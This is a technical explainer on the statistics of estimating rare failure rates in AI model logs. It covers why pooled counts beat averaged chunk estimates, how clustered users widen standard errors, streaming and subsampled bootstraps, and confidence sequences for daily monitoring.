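Averaging failure rates estimated separately for each hour or machine reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the chunks share. If each chunk's estimate has bias b and variance v, the average over m independent chunks has variance v/m but still has bias b. Its mean squared error is b² + v/m, so with thousands of chunks nearly all the remaining error can come from bias.

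Applying a nonlinear step to each chunk and then averaging the results gives a different answer from applying it once to the chunks' combined totals. Nonlinear steps include dividing by a number that varies between chunks, taking a logarithm and replacing negative values with zero. Adding up the chunks' totals before computing the estimate avoids most of the bias that averaging causes. This pooled estimate can still have some bias, but only as much as an estimate from a single chunk the size of the whole log.

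### Chunks of unequal size

Suppose one chunk has 10 failures in 1,000,000 transcripts and another has 5 in 1,000. Their rates are 0.001% and 0.5%, which average 0.25%. The pooled rate is 15/1,001,000, or 0.0015%, about 167 times lower. In the simple average, each transcript in the small chunk counts 1,000 times as much as one in the large chunk.

Weighting each chunk's rate by its number of transcripts fixes this completely, because N × K/N is K. Tepavčević, Jakovetić and Savić (2026), in *One-shot Distributed Learning via Weighted Averaging with Server-side Information*, use this case to show when averaging is harmless. The size-weighted average of simple proportions equals the pooled proportion for any number of chunks. An unweighted average is also unbiased if every chunk has the same true failure rate, but with the two chunks above, its standard error would be 16 times that of the pooled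 rate.

Sometimes the analyst wants the unweighted average. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) compares two ways of measuring a rate when each user makes several visits to a website. One divides all events by all visits, and the other averages the users' individual rates. Suppose one heavy user of a chatbot has 20 failures in 1,000 turns, and nine light users have none in 10 turns each. The failure rate per turn is 1.8%, but the average user's rate is 0.2%. Both are legitimate quantities to estimate, and the paper cites a report from the search company Yandex that they can move in different directions. An average over users describes the typical user, but averaging over files or machines is rarely useful.

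### Ratios with a random denominator

A failure rate per turn can be biased even if every chunk has the same number of transcripts, because the number of turns still varies. If a chunk should have 100 turns, having only 80 raises the rate by 25%, while having 120 lowers it by only 17%. For a chunk of n transcripts, the bias is approximately

[R·s_x² − s_xy]/(n·x̄²),

where R is the true failure rate per turn, x̄ and s_x² are the mean and variance of the number of turns per transcript, and s_xy is the covariance between turns and failures.

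If every turn is equally likely to be a failure, s_xy equals R·s_x² and the bias is zero. If instead each transcript has the same chance of containing one failure, however long it is, s_xy is zero and the chunk's rate is too high on average by a fraction s_x²/(n·x̄²) of the true rate. For example, if each chunk holds one customer's 25 transcripts from one day, and transcripts average 10 turns with a standard deviation of 10, the rate is about 4% too high on average.

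With 40,000 such chunks and a failure in one transcript out of 1,000, the log contains about 1,000 failures and the standard error is about 3%. With 100 times as many chunks, the standard error falls to 0.3%, but the average is still 4% too high. Larger chunks reduce this bias, to 0.04% at 2,500 transcripts per chunk.

The bias can also be negative. Tepavčević and colleagues work out an example that would fit a log in which half the agent runs have one user message and one tool call, and the other half have four messages and 16 tool calls. The true ratio is 17/5, or 3.4 tool calls per message. The ratio from a chunk of n runs is about 3.4 − 0.576/n on average, so chunks of ten runs average about 3.34, and adding more chunks of that size doesn't remove the bias.

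This problem is well known in online experiments. *STATE* (2024) notes that the estimated difference between two ratios is biased, but approaches the true difference as the sample grows. For chunked data, this helps only if the sample used in each division grows. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) therefore combines the numerators and denominators separately and divides once at the end.

### Grader corrections clipped at zero

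The Rogan-Gladen correction subtracts the grader's false positive rate from the measured rate, so it gives a negative result when a chunk's measured rate happens to fall below the false positive rate. Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, describe the usual remedy in antibody surveys, which is to replace a negative estimate with zero. They needed it in a survey of North Carolina residents, where the share of positive tests was below the test's estimated false positive rate. This makes sense for a single survey, because the true rate can't be negative, so zero is always closer to it than a negative estimate is.

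Clipping negative chunk estimates to zero before averaging biases the average upward. Suppose the true failure rate is zero, the grader has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, and each chunk has 10,000 records. A chunk then has ten false flags on average. A chunk with 13 flags has a corrected rate of +33 per 100,000, and one with seven has a rate of −33, which is clipped to zero. Because clipping removes only the negative errors, the positive ones no longer cancel out. The excess over ten flags averages 1.25 per chunk when chunks below ten count as zero. Dividing this by 10,000 × 0.899 (recall minus the false positive rate) gives a reported rate of about 14 per 100,000, even though the true rate is zero.

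That rate would be substantial in practice. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's production rates in 11 categories of disallowed content, and six were below 14 per 100,000 turns. Their figures come from pooled counts without this correction, so clipping did not affect them.

If the analyst keeps the negative values, the average over equal-sized chunks equals the pooled estimate, because the correction only subtracts one constant and divides by another. The analyst can then clip once at the end. With 1,000 chunks, this adds about 0.4 per 100,000 on average, instead of the 14 added by clipping each chunk.

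Clipping bias shrinks more slowly than ratio bias as chunks get larger. It is proportional to the standard error of one chunk, so making the chunks 100 times larger cuts it only tenfold, to 1.4 per 100,000. It matters mainly when the true rate is close to zero. At a true rate of 100 per 100,000, few chunks of 10,000 have negative estimates, and clipping adds about 0.2.

A batch with no flags may still contain failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the grader of an AI agent that handles customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and it flagged nothing in one batch. Dividing zero flags by the recall still gives zero, so this correction can't be used to estimate how many failures the grader missed there. The pooled total should still include the batch's zero flags and all its transcripts, because dropping the batch would raise the measured rate.

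### Weights estimated from the failure counts

When averaging estimates, analysts often weight each one by the inverse of its variance. This gives the most precise average if the estimates all measure the same quantity and their variances are known. But analysts usually estimate a chunk's variance from its failure count, so a chunk that has few failures by chance appears very precise and gets a large weight.

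Suppose each chunk has 40,000 transcripts and one in 10,000 is a failure, so the expected count is four per chunk. The analyst weights each chunk by the inverse of its variance. The variance of a rare count is about equal to its mean, so the analyst uses the observed count as the variance. A chunk with two failures gets a weight of 1/2 and one with eight gets 1/8, which makes their weighted average 3.2 instead of 5. The analyst drops chunks with no failures because their weight would be infinite. Over many chunks, the weighted average comes to 3.03 failures, or 7.6 per 100,000 transcripts instead of the true 10.

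Mighell derived this bias for telescope counts in *Parameter Estimation in Astronomy with Poisson-Distributed Data*. Giving the empty chunks a variance of 1 instead of dropping them doesn't help, since the average in the example then falls to 2.9. Mighell found that the average with this variance is about one count too low whenever the true mean is above about three. The error is 20% for a mean of five and 1% for a mean of 100. But 10,000 chunks with 100 failures each have a million failures, so the standard error is 0.1%, a tenth of the bias. In general, this bias exceeds the standard error once there are more chunks than failures per chunk.

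Mighell removes the bias by adding one to every nonzero count and weighting each chunk by 1/(original count + 1). For a failure rate, it is simpler to add up the failures and divide by the number of transcripts.

Knowing the true variances would not solve the problem if the chunks have different failure rates. Take two equally large chunks with true rates of 10 and 100 per 100,000. Inverse-variance weights would give an average of 18, while the pooled rate is 55. In simulations where larger effects had larger variances, *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) also found that inverse-variance weighting underestimated the average effect, while equal weighting did not.

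### Medians, maxima and logarithms of zero

Averaging chunk medians gives a biased estimate of the overall median when the values are skewed. If the costs of agent runs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1, the true median is $0.69, but the medians of chunks of five runs average $0.78. With 101 runs per chunk, the average is $0.70. The median of hourly failure rates is zero whenever more than half the hours have no failures. If 0.5 failures are expected per hour, about 61% of hours have none.

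Averaging the chunk maxima gives a number that depends mostly on chunk size. If run times are exponential with a mean of one hour, the longest of 1,000 runs takes about 7.5 hours on average. The longest of a million runs takes about 14.4 hours, but splitting them into 1,000 chunks of 1,000 runs and averaging the maxima would still give about 7.5 hours.

Analysts who compare models by the ratio of their failure rates often average logarithms, and the logarithm is minus infinity for a chunk with no failures. If they drop those chunks, the estimate is still too low. With four expected failures per chunk, averaging the logarithms of the remaining counts and converting back gives 3.6. *Simulations for the Q statistic with constant and inverse variance weights* (2022) describes a standard correction that adds ½ to the count and to the sample size, which nearly removes the bias in the logarithm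 when samples are large. With this correction, the estimate in the example is 3.99.

The correction is inaccurate when most chunks contain no failures. With 0.1 expected failures per chunk, averaging the corrected logarithms gives an estimate of about 0.56, more than five times too high. The smoothed rate (K + ½)/(N + 1), which OpenAI used to avoid zeros, has the same problem if an analyst averages it across chunks. For chunks of 10,000 transcripts and a true rate of 1 per 100,000, the smoothed rates average 6 per 100,000 because the formula adds half a failure to each chunk. Applying the formula once to the total from 1,000 such chunks adds only half a failure to about 100.

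### Averaging fitted models

Some safety statistics come from a fitted model rather than a count. A developer might use logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how the chance of failure depends on a transcript's length, language and product. If the log is too large for one machine, several machines can each fit the model to one chunk and send only the coefficients to a central machine, which averages them.

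Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, worked out how accurate this is. They assume that N records are split evenly and at random over m machines, with n = N/m records on each, and that the function the model minimises is smooth. The mean squared error of the averaged coefficients is then at most

C₁/(mn) + C₂/n² + smaller terms,

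where C₁ and C₂ depend on the model and the data but not on m or n. The first term is mainly variance, and it shrinks with the total number of records just as it would in a pooled fit. The second comes from the bias of each machine's fit, so it shrinks only if the chunks get larger. Averaging therefore matches the pooled fit's rate of improvement as long as m is at most about n, or equivalently √N. For a billion records, this would allow about 31,600 chunks of 31,600 records each.

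This result is an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't prove that averaging fails with more chunks. Tepavčević and colleagues show that it does fail if the bias of each fit is proportional to 1/n. If the bias falls as 1/n², the number of chunks can grow as fast as n³. They also tested averaging on image classification, where a central machine had 8,192 images and the other machines split another 32,768. As the number of other machines rose from 2 to 512, the accuracy of a nonlinear classifier fell from 85.6% to 80.7%. Using only the central machine's images would have been three percentage points more accurate than including the fits from the 512 other machines.

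The smoothness assumption is also necessary. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example where the curvature of the function changes abruptly at the true value. The bias of each fit then falls only as 1/√n, and the squared error of the average stays at the order of 1/n however many machines there are. Clipping at zero similarly produces a bias of the same order because the rule changes abruptly at zero.

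Rare failures lower the limit on the number of chunks because they make C₁ and C₂ very large. In an intercept-only logistic model, the coefficient is the log odds of failure. If each chunk has μ expected failures and μ isn't too small, the average coefficient is too low by about 1/(2μ). This bias exceeds the standard error of the average once there are more than about 4μ chunks. For a log of a billion transcripts with 100,000 failures, that limit is about 630 chunks instead of 31,600. The estimated odds are only about 0.3% too low with 630 chunks, but about 5% too low with 10,000.

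*A Selective Review on Statistical Methods for Massive Data Computation* (2024) argues that theory for rare events should let the failure probability approach zero as the sample grows, which the usual analysis of averaging doesn't do. The fitting method also affects the direction of the bias. In simulations for *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), Bayesian logistic models with weak priors overestimated rare outcomes in small samples, while the standard method underestimated them. Neither bias appeared with 4,000 records and a true rate of 1%, or about 40 expected events.

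Rosenblatt and Nadler (2014), in *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, calculated the error rather than a bound on it. With a fixed number of coefficients and enough records on each of m machines, averaging is as accurate as a pooled fit to leading order. The next term in the error contains the bias, which is m times larger for the average than for the pooled fit. Ordinary linear regression has no such bias if the relationship is linear, so it loses very little accuracy from averaging. In their simulations with 50 coefficients, logistic and other nonlinear models lost much more.

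Averaging loses accuracy when models have many coefficients, even if they are linear. If each machine has only five records per coefficient, Rosenblatt and Nadler's formula for least squares implies that averaging over many machines gives a mean squared error about 25% higher than the pooled fit. Their results assume that records are split equally and at random, which isn't true of chunks by hour or customer. If the effect of transcript length differs between customers, the averaged coefficient may differ from the pooled one even when the chunks are very large. Assigning transcripts to machines by a hash of the conversation ID makes the split close to random.

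### Correcting the averaged fit

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the bias and subtract it. Each machine fits the model twice, once to all n of its records and once to a random fraction r of them. If the bias of the full fit θ₁ is b/n, the bias of the smaller fit θ₂ is about b/(rn). In the combination

(θ₁ − r·θ₂)/(1 − r)

the two biases cancel. The squared-bias term falls from order 1/n² to 1/n³, so the number of machines can grow to about n² instead of n. The correction adds some variance because it uses the difference between two noisy fits. On a search engine's advertising data, with about 240 million records and 740,000 variables, the corrected method performed better than plain averaging.

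Huang and Huo (2015), in *A Distributed One-Step Estimator*, improve the average with one more round of communication:

1. Each machine fits the model and sends its coefficients to the central machine.
2. The central machine averages the coefficients and sends the average back.
3. Each machine calculates the gradient (the slope of its objective function) and the Hessian (the curvature) at that average.
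4. The central machine averages the gradients and Hessians over all machines and uses them to take one Newton step, which moves the coefficients towards the point where the overall gradient is zero.

This works because gradients and Hessians, like failure counts, are sums over records, so the central machine can combine them exactly. It then performs the nonlinear step once, using information from the whole log. The table shows mean squared errors from their test of logistic regression with 100 coefficients and 131,072 records.

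| Machines | Records per machine | Average | One-step | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,384 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 0.088 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 0.322 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1.796 | 0.151 | 0.023 |

With 128 machines, the average has 79 times the error of the pooled fit, even though 128 is well below √N (362). The condition m < √N therefore describes how the number of machines may grow with the log, but it isn't a safe limit for a particular model. The one-step method also fails to match the pooled fit at 128 machines because its starting point is too inaccurate.

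In a separate test with 8,192 records on 64 machines, Huang and Huo compared the one-step method with the subsampling correction. The mean squared error was 0.0059 for plain averaging, 0.0022 with subsampling and 0.0015 for both the one-step method and the pooled fit. The one-step method is the better choice if the machines can communicate twice. *A review of distributed statistical inference* (2023) describes repeating the update several times, which brings the result closer to the pooled fit. If the Hessians are too large to send from every machine, one machine can collect gradients and coefficients from the others and estimate the correction terms itself, as described in *Communication-efficient Distributed Newton-like Optimization with Gradients and M-estimators* (2022).

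Changing how the records are divided can also help when failures are rare. *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Li, Zhu and Wang, 2023) compared spreading the rare cases randomly over the machines with copying all of them to every machine. Copying worked best, combined with inverse probability weights to correct for the excess of rare cases. In the log with a billion transcripts and 100,000 failures, each of 10,000 machines would have all 100,000 failures instead of about ten. This requires labeling the whole log before splitting it.

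### What to store for each chunk

The table lists what to store for common safety statistics. "Exact" means that the combined result equals the result of processing the same records all at once, though the grader's labels may still be wrong.

| Statistic | Store for each chunk | How to combine | Result | Unweighted average of chunk results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per transcript | Failures, transcripts | Add both, divide once | Exact | Exact if chunks are equally large, otherwise often biased |
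| Failure rate per turn | Failures, turns | Add both, divide once | Exact | Often biased, especially with small chunks |
| Rate from a weighted sample | Sum of weighted failures, sum of weights | Add both, divide once | Exact | Often biased |
| Average of users' own rates | Sum of users' rates, number of users, with each user in one chunk | Add both, divide once | Exact | Exact if chunks have equally many users |
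| Grader-corrected rate | Flags, transcripts | Add both, correct once, clip last | Exact | Biased if clipped in each chunk |
| Ratio of two models' failure rates | Failures and transcripts for each model | Add, then divide; take any logarithm last | Exact | Biased, or undefined if a chunk has no failures |
| Variance | Count, mean, sum of squared deviations | Merge formula | Exact | Omits differences between chunk means |
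| Number of affected users | Hashed user IDs | Merge lists, remove duplicates | Exact | Not a count for the whole log |
| Number of all users | HyperLogLog summary | Keep the larger value in each register | Approximate | Not a count for the whole log |
| Median or percentile of whole numbers | Number of records with each value | Add counts | Exact | Often biased |
| Median or percentile of other values | KLL sketch | Merge sketches | Approximate | Often biased |
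| Maximum | Maximum | Take the largest | Exact | Too low |
| Linear regression | Sums of squares and cross-products | Add, solve once | Exact | Approximate; unbiased if the relationship is linear |
| Logistic regression | Coefficients, then gradient and Hessian at their average | One or more Newton steps | Approximate | Biased, especially with few failures per chunk |

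## How uncertain is the rate when users and days recur?

Adding up the totals from every chunk gives the right failure rate, but the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), can be far too small because it assumes that transcripts are independent. One user may make the same forbidden request 50 times. A faulty automated client may repeat a failing request thousands of times in a night, and an attacker may send a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) from hundreds of accounts. A thousand failures with a single cause provide little more information about next month's rate than one failure would. Statisticians call a group of related transcripts a cluster.

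### The design effect

Suppose a log contains G users with m transcripts each, and the labels of any two transcripts from the same user have correlation ρ. The variance of one user's failure count is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, or p(1 − p)·[m + m(m − 1)ρ]. Adding this up over G independent users and dividing by (Gm)² gives the variance of the failure rate:

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/(Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

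The first factor is the usual variance for Gm independent transcripts, and the factor in brackets is the design effect. With 50 transcripts per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect equals 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The standard error is therefore 1.86 times the usual one, and a million transcripts from 20,000 users are as informative as about 290,000 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.05 is high for a rare failure. If one of a user's transcripts is a failure, each of the others has about a 5% chance of being one too, which is 500 times the average if the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. For rare failures, the design effect is approximately Σy²/Σy, where y is the number of failures in each user's transcripts. This is the average number of failures per user, weighting each user by their number of failures, so an analyst can calculate it from the failures alone.

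The correction isn't always necessary. If the analyst drew single transcripts at random and is estimating only the failure rate in the log, the usual formula is correct however similar a user's transcripts are. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that whether to allow for clusters depends on how the data were sampled, not on correlation alone. The design effect matters when the analyst sampled whole users, or wants to draw conclusions about next month or about users outside the log.

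Even then, drawing single transcripts at random helps, because the sample contains fewer transcripts from each cluster. In a 1% sample from the log above, the design effect falls from 3.45 to 1 + 0.01 × 2.45, or 1.02. Because so many people use ChatGPT, most of the 700,000 conversations in OpenAI's sample probably came from different users. Ordinary repeat users would then add little uncertainty to its rates, but a very large attack campaign could still add more.

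Conventional tests of language models have the same problem when they include several versions of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Unequal users and dominant accounts

Some users produce far more transcripts than others, so we can replace m in the design effect with Σm²/Σm, the average number of transcripts from the user who produced a randomly chosen transcript. Suppose 99 people have 10 transcripts each and one automated client has 4,010. The mean is still 50 per user, but Σm²/Σm is 3,218. With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 162, instead of the 3.45 we would get by using the mean.

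This version still assumes that all users have the same underlying failure rate and the same correlation. The delta method needs neither assumption. If user i has y_i failures in x_i turns and R is the overall rate Σy/Σx, then

Var(R) ≈ Σ(y_i − R·x_i)²/(Σx_i)².

Each term compares a user's failures with the number we would expect from that user's activity. The variance formula is the same as the one for a rate per turn in sampled transcripts, but applied to users' totals. It also matches the clustered standard error that Miller proposed for language model tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out Miller's formula, which adds the products of the errors for every pair of questions in a cluster. Squaring the cluster's total error produces the same products.

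Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, tested the delta method on simulated data with 1,000 clusters of very different sizes. The estimated rate had a true standard error of 0.0090. Treating observations as independent gave 0.0052, while the delta method gave 0.0091. A mixed-effects model, a common alternative for clustered data, also gave a good standard error, but it estimated the rate as 0.547 instead of 0.667 because it weights clusters almost equally and the large clusters in this simulation had higher rates.

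The delta method can also show that a rate depends mostly on one account. Suppose 10,000 users send 100 turns each and the log contains 100 failures, a rate of 10 per 100,000. If 100 different users had one failure each, the standard error is 1.0 per 100,000. If one account had 60 failures and 40 other users had one each, the standard error is 6.0 per 100,000, and the normal 95% interval runs from −2 to 22 per 100,000.

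An interval that extends below zero isn't much use, and no formula can be used to estimate how often such accounts will appear from a single example. It is more informative to report the 6 per 100,000 from that account separately from the 4.0 per 100,000 (standard error 0.6) from everyone else. Leaving out the account would change the quantity being estimated, so the developer would have to disclose the exclusion.

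The variance formula is also unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the formula needs about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also found that normal intervals fail on small clustered tests. When failures are rare, the formula's reliability depends more on the number of users with a failure than on the number of users in the log.

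Analysts also have to choose the right clusters. If an attacker spreads 500 failures over 500 accounts, clustering by account treats those failures as independent. A developer who can link the accounts, for example through payment details or nearly identical prompts, should treat the campaign as one cluster. For business products, the natural cluster is often the customer's organisation, because all its employees may use the same instructions and software.

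### Reading only a few chunks

Reading a few whole files takes less work than picking single transcripts from all of them, but it makes each file a cluster. Suppose a log has 10,000 hourly files of 100,000 transcripts each, and one transcript in 10,000 is a failure. An analyst reads ten randomly chosen files and finds about 100 failures. If the transcripts were independent, the relative standard error would be 10%.

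If the true rate varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of half its mean, choosing only ten hours adds a relative error of 50%/√10, or 15.8%, which brings the total to 18.7%. Ten files that were each ten times as large would still give an error of 16.1%, while 100 files of the original size, with the same amount of data, would give 5.9%. Labeling 100 random transcripts from each of the 10,000 files requires no more labels than the original ten files and gives an error of about 10%.

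To estimate the standard error from a sample of files, the analyst can use the delta method with file totals in place of user totals. With only ten files, a 95% interval should extend about 2.26 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. The files also have to be chosen at random, because the ten newest may all come from the same night. If the developer assigns users to files by a hash of the user ID, each file is close to a random sample of users, and only the correlation within users remains.

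### The streaming Poisson bootstrap

The delta method requires each user's total, but a user's records may be spread over many machines. If a user has two failures on one machine and three on another, the squared total is 25, but squaring each machine's count and adding the results gives only 13. Chamandy, Muralidharan and colleagues describe this problem at Google in *Estimating Uncertainty for Massive Data Streams*. Bringing each user's records together there took too much computing for most analyses.

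The bootstrap is a general way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data. The ordinary version draws as many users as the log contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the rate for each such resample, and the spread of the results estimates the standard error. But all the counts in a resample have to add up to the number of users, so separate machines can't choose them independently. The Poisson bootstrap removes this restriction by giving each user an independent random weight with a mean of 1. The weight is 0 for 37% of users, 1 for another 37%, 2 for 18% and higher for the rest. The program

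1. hashes the user ID of each record and uses the result to start a random number generator;
2. generates B Poisson weights, one for each resample;
3. multiplies the record's failures and turns by each weight and adds them to that resample's running totals;
4. adds the totals across all chunks and divides failures by turns in each resample;
5. takes the standard deviation of the B rates as the standard error, or their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

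The hash gives a user the same weights on every machine without the machines having to communicate. If a user has 2 failures in 40 turns in Monday's chunk and 1 in 10 in Tuesday's, a resample that gives the user weight 2 counts 6 failures in 100 turns. Independent weights for the two days would treat them as if they came from different users and make the standard error too small.

The total number of users varies slightly between resamples. According to Najmi's *An introduction to the Poisson bootstrap* (2015), this makes no practical difference to ratios of sums once there are at least 100 independent units. Najmi suggests 1,000 resamples for percentile intervals and says that as few as 20 can give a useful standard error. By Chamandy and colleagues' formula, a standard error is uncertain by about 16% with 20 resamples and 2% with 1,000. In their test on Google advertising data, intervals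 from 20 resamples performed poorly and those from 1,000 seemed adequate. Storing both totals for 1,000 resamples, 20 failure categories and 50 countries takes about 16 megabytes.

Generating 1,000 weights for every record takes a lot of computation. Chamandy and colleagues also describe a method that needs less computation because each record updates only one bucket. It hashes each user into one of b buckets and calculates a failure rate for each bucket. The variance of the overall rate is approximately the variance between the bucket rates, divided by b. For large logs, the result is about as precise as a bootstrap with b resamples.

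When failures are rare, a simpler calculation often works. The developer collects the IDs of users with at least one failure, adds up each user's failures across chunks to get y, and estimates the standard error as √(Σy²)/Σx. This ignores the failures expected from each user's activity, which is a good approximation unless some accounts are so large that we would expect several failures from them.

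### The bag of little bootstraps

Kleiner, Talwalkar and colleagues (2011), in *A Scalable Bootstrap for Massive Data*, wanted a method for estimates that are expensive to compute on the whole log. An ordinary bootstrap resample contains about 63% of the distinct users, so it is almost as large as the log. Their method, the bag of little bootstraps, works on small subsets:

1. Draw s random subsets of b users each from the n users in the log, with all of each user's transcripts.
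2. In one subset, draw n times with replacement from its b users, and record only how often each user comes up.
3. Calculate the estimate with these counts as weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times, and calculate a standard error or interval from the results.
5. Do the same for the other subsets and average the standard errors or the interval limits.

Because the counts add up to n, each resample represents a log of the full size and the standard error needs no rescaling. In Kleiner and colleagues' example of a million one-megabyte records, an ordinary resample takes up about 632 gigabytes, while a subset of n^0.6, or 3,981, records takes up about 4 gigabytes. In most of their simulations, one or two subsets were enough when each held n^0.9 records, and 10 to 20 were enough when each held n^0.6. The smallest subsets gave less accurate intervals in the hardest classification problem.

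The bag of little bootstraps is risky for rare failures because it averages standard errors from small subsets. Suppose 100 of a million users have one failure each. A subset of 3,981 users contains 0.4 affected users on average, and two-thirds of subsets contain none and so give a standard error of zero. The average standard error is more than 40% too low. With 1,000 affected users, it is about 4% too low. The Poisson bootstrap uses every failure, so it is the better choice for a failure rate. The bag of little bootstraps is more useful for fitted models with many failures per subset.

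Neither method handles a dominant account well. In the example where one account has 60 of the 100 failures, the Poisson bootstrap's rates cluster around 4, 10 and 16 per 100,000, depending on the account's weight. The bag of little bootstraps, with ten subsets of 251 users, would leave the account out of every subset about three-quarters of the time. *Robust, scalable and fast bootstrap method for analyzing large scale data* (2015) shows that a single outlying record can ruin the bag of little bootstraps' results for least-squares regression. A developer should check how much removing each of the largest accounts changes the rate before relying on an interval from either bootstrap.

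### Comparing weeks with many of the same users

When users return, the estimates for different weeks become correlated. The variance of a change between two weeks is

Var(R₂ − R₁) = Var(R₂) + Var(R₁) − 2·Cov(R₁, R₂).

Suppose two weekly rates each have a standard error of 2 per 100,000 and a correlation of 0.5. The change from one week to the next has a standard error of 2.0, instead of 2.8 if the weeks were independent, because differences between users partly cancel out. The average of the two weeks has a standard error of 1.7 instead of 1.4, because the second week adds less new information.

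Deng and colleagues warn against estimating the covariance only from users active in both weeks, because those users tend to be the heavier ones. They include everyone who appeared in either week and enter zeros for any week a user was absent. The Poisson bootstrap achieves the same thing if it uses the same hash in both weeks, so that each user keeps the same weight. The spread of the differences between the resampled rates then gives the standard error of the change.

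### Pinterest's weekly alerts

Days can also be correlated, because a news event or a change to the grader can affect several in a row. Dobi and colleagues' system at Pinterest monitors the average of the last seven daily rates. If the daily errors are independent, the variance of this average is one-seventh of a single day's. A test at the 5% level that compares two separate weeks then has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.76 times the half-width of the daily 95% interval.

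The table shows the typical settings that Dobi and colleagues report for three policy areas.

| Policy area | Labels per day | Detectable weekly change, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

A smaller change is detectable in area C than in area B, even though area C has a tenth as many labels. The areas differ in how common violations are and how well the risk scores predict them.

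Dobi and colleagues call this calculation a best case. If the rates of days ℓ apart have correlation ρ_ℓ, the variance of the weekly average grows by a factor of

1 + 2·Σ(1 − ℓ/7)·ρ_ℓ, for ℓ = 1 to 6.

If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each further day of separation, the variance is 2.43 times as large and the standard error 1.56 times as large. If the two weeks are still independent of each other, the smallest detectable change rises from 6% to 9.4%. Pinterest therefore checks its detectable changes against the variation in past data.

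The system alerts an on-call employee when a weekly change exceeds the detectable change for that policy. This threshold is about 2.8 standard errors, so under the best-case assumptions a single comparison has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. A real change of exactly that size would trigger the alert only half the time. With the correlations in the example, the threshold is only 1.8 true standard errors, and the chance of a false alarm rises to about 7%.

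More labels would not prevent all such alerts, because in many of Pinterest's policy areas, labelling decisions and shifts in topics cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does. When the same heavily viewed violation appears in several consecutive daily samples, policy experts decide whether it reflects an unclear policy, a new threat or a labelling error.

### Checking the rate every day

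If nothing has changed, thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level still have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm. Repeatedly testing a growing sample causes a similar problem. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a comparison of six equally good language models, with 200 checks as the sample grew. Methods designed for a single check at the 5% level produced a false claim about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for a method designed for repeated checks. With only one planned check, the single-check methods erred in less than 4% of runs.

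An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at a single planned check. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one contains the true value, so an analyst can check the results at any time and stop once they are precise enough. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues developed versions whose widths shrink towards zero as data accumulate (*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, 2018). *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such sequences to test models with fewer questions.

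*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduced versions that need only the estimate and its standard error, but are approximate and require large samples. One such sequence is

R_t ± SE_t·√[(1 + T/t)·(ln(1 + t/T) + 2·ln(1/α))].

Here t is the number of independent units (such as users) so far, R_t and SE_t are the current rate and its standard error, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The analyst chooses the constant T in advance.

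The formula comes from a betting argument. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the true rate has a particular value. If the claim is correct, the game is fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this inequality as the formal guarantee behind such monitoring. Let S be the sum of the units' deviations from the claimed value, each divided by the standard deviation. Averaging over bet sizes drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/T gives the gambler's wealth as exp(S²/(2(t + T)))/√(1 + t/T). The confidence sequence contains every rate for which this wealth is still below 1/α.

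The interval is narrowest relative to the standard error at t = 8.2T, where it extends 3.03 standard errors to either side. This is 1.55 times the usual 1.96, so matching the usual width would take 2.4 times as many labels. The table shows how the interval compares with the usual one for a developer who finds ten failures a day, all from different users, and sets T so that the interval reaches this narrowest point on day 10.

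| Day | Failures found | Margin of ordinary 95% interval | Margin of 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | ±20% | ±30% |
| 30 | 300 | ±11% | ±18% |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±6.2% | ±10.3% |
| 365 | 3,650 | ±3.2% | ±5.7% |

For up to about 20 planned checks, the Bonferroni correction is simpler and gives intervals no wider than this sequence's. It divides the 5% error rate by the number of checks, which the analyst has to fix in advance. The checks don't have to be independent.

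A confidence sequence doesn't by itself correct for returning users. If the same people appear every day, treating each day's users as new makes SE_t too small. One solution is to divide users into 30 groups by a hash of their IDs and monitor a different group each day, so that nobody appears twice in 30 days. This doesn't remove correlations caused by campaigns or news events that affect many users at once.

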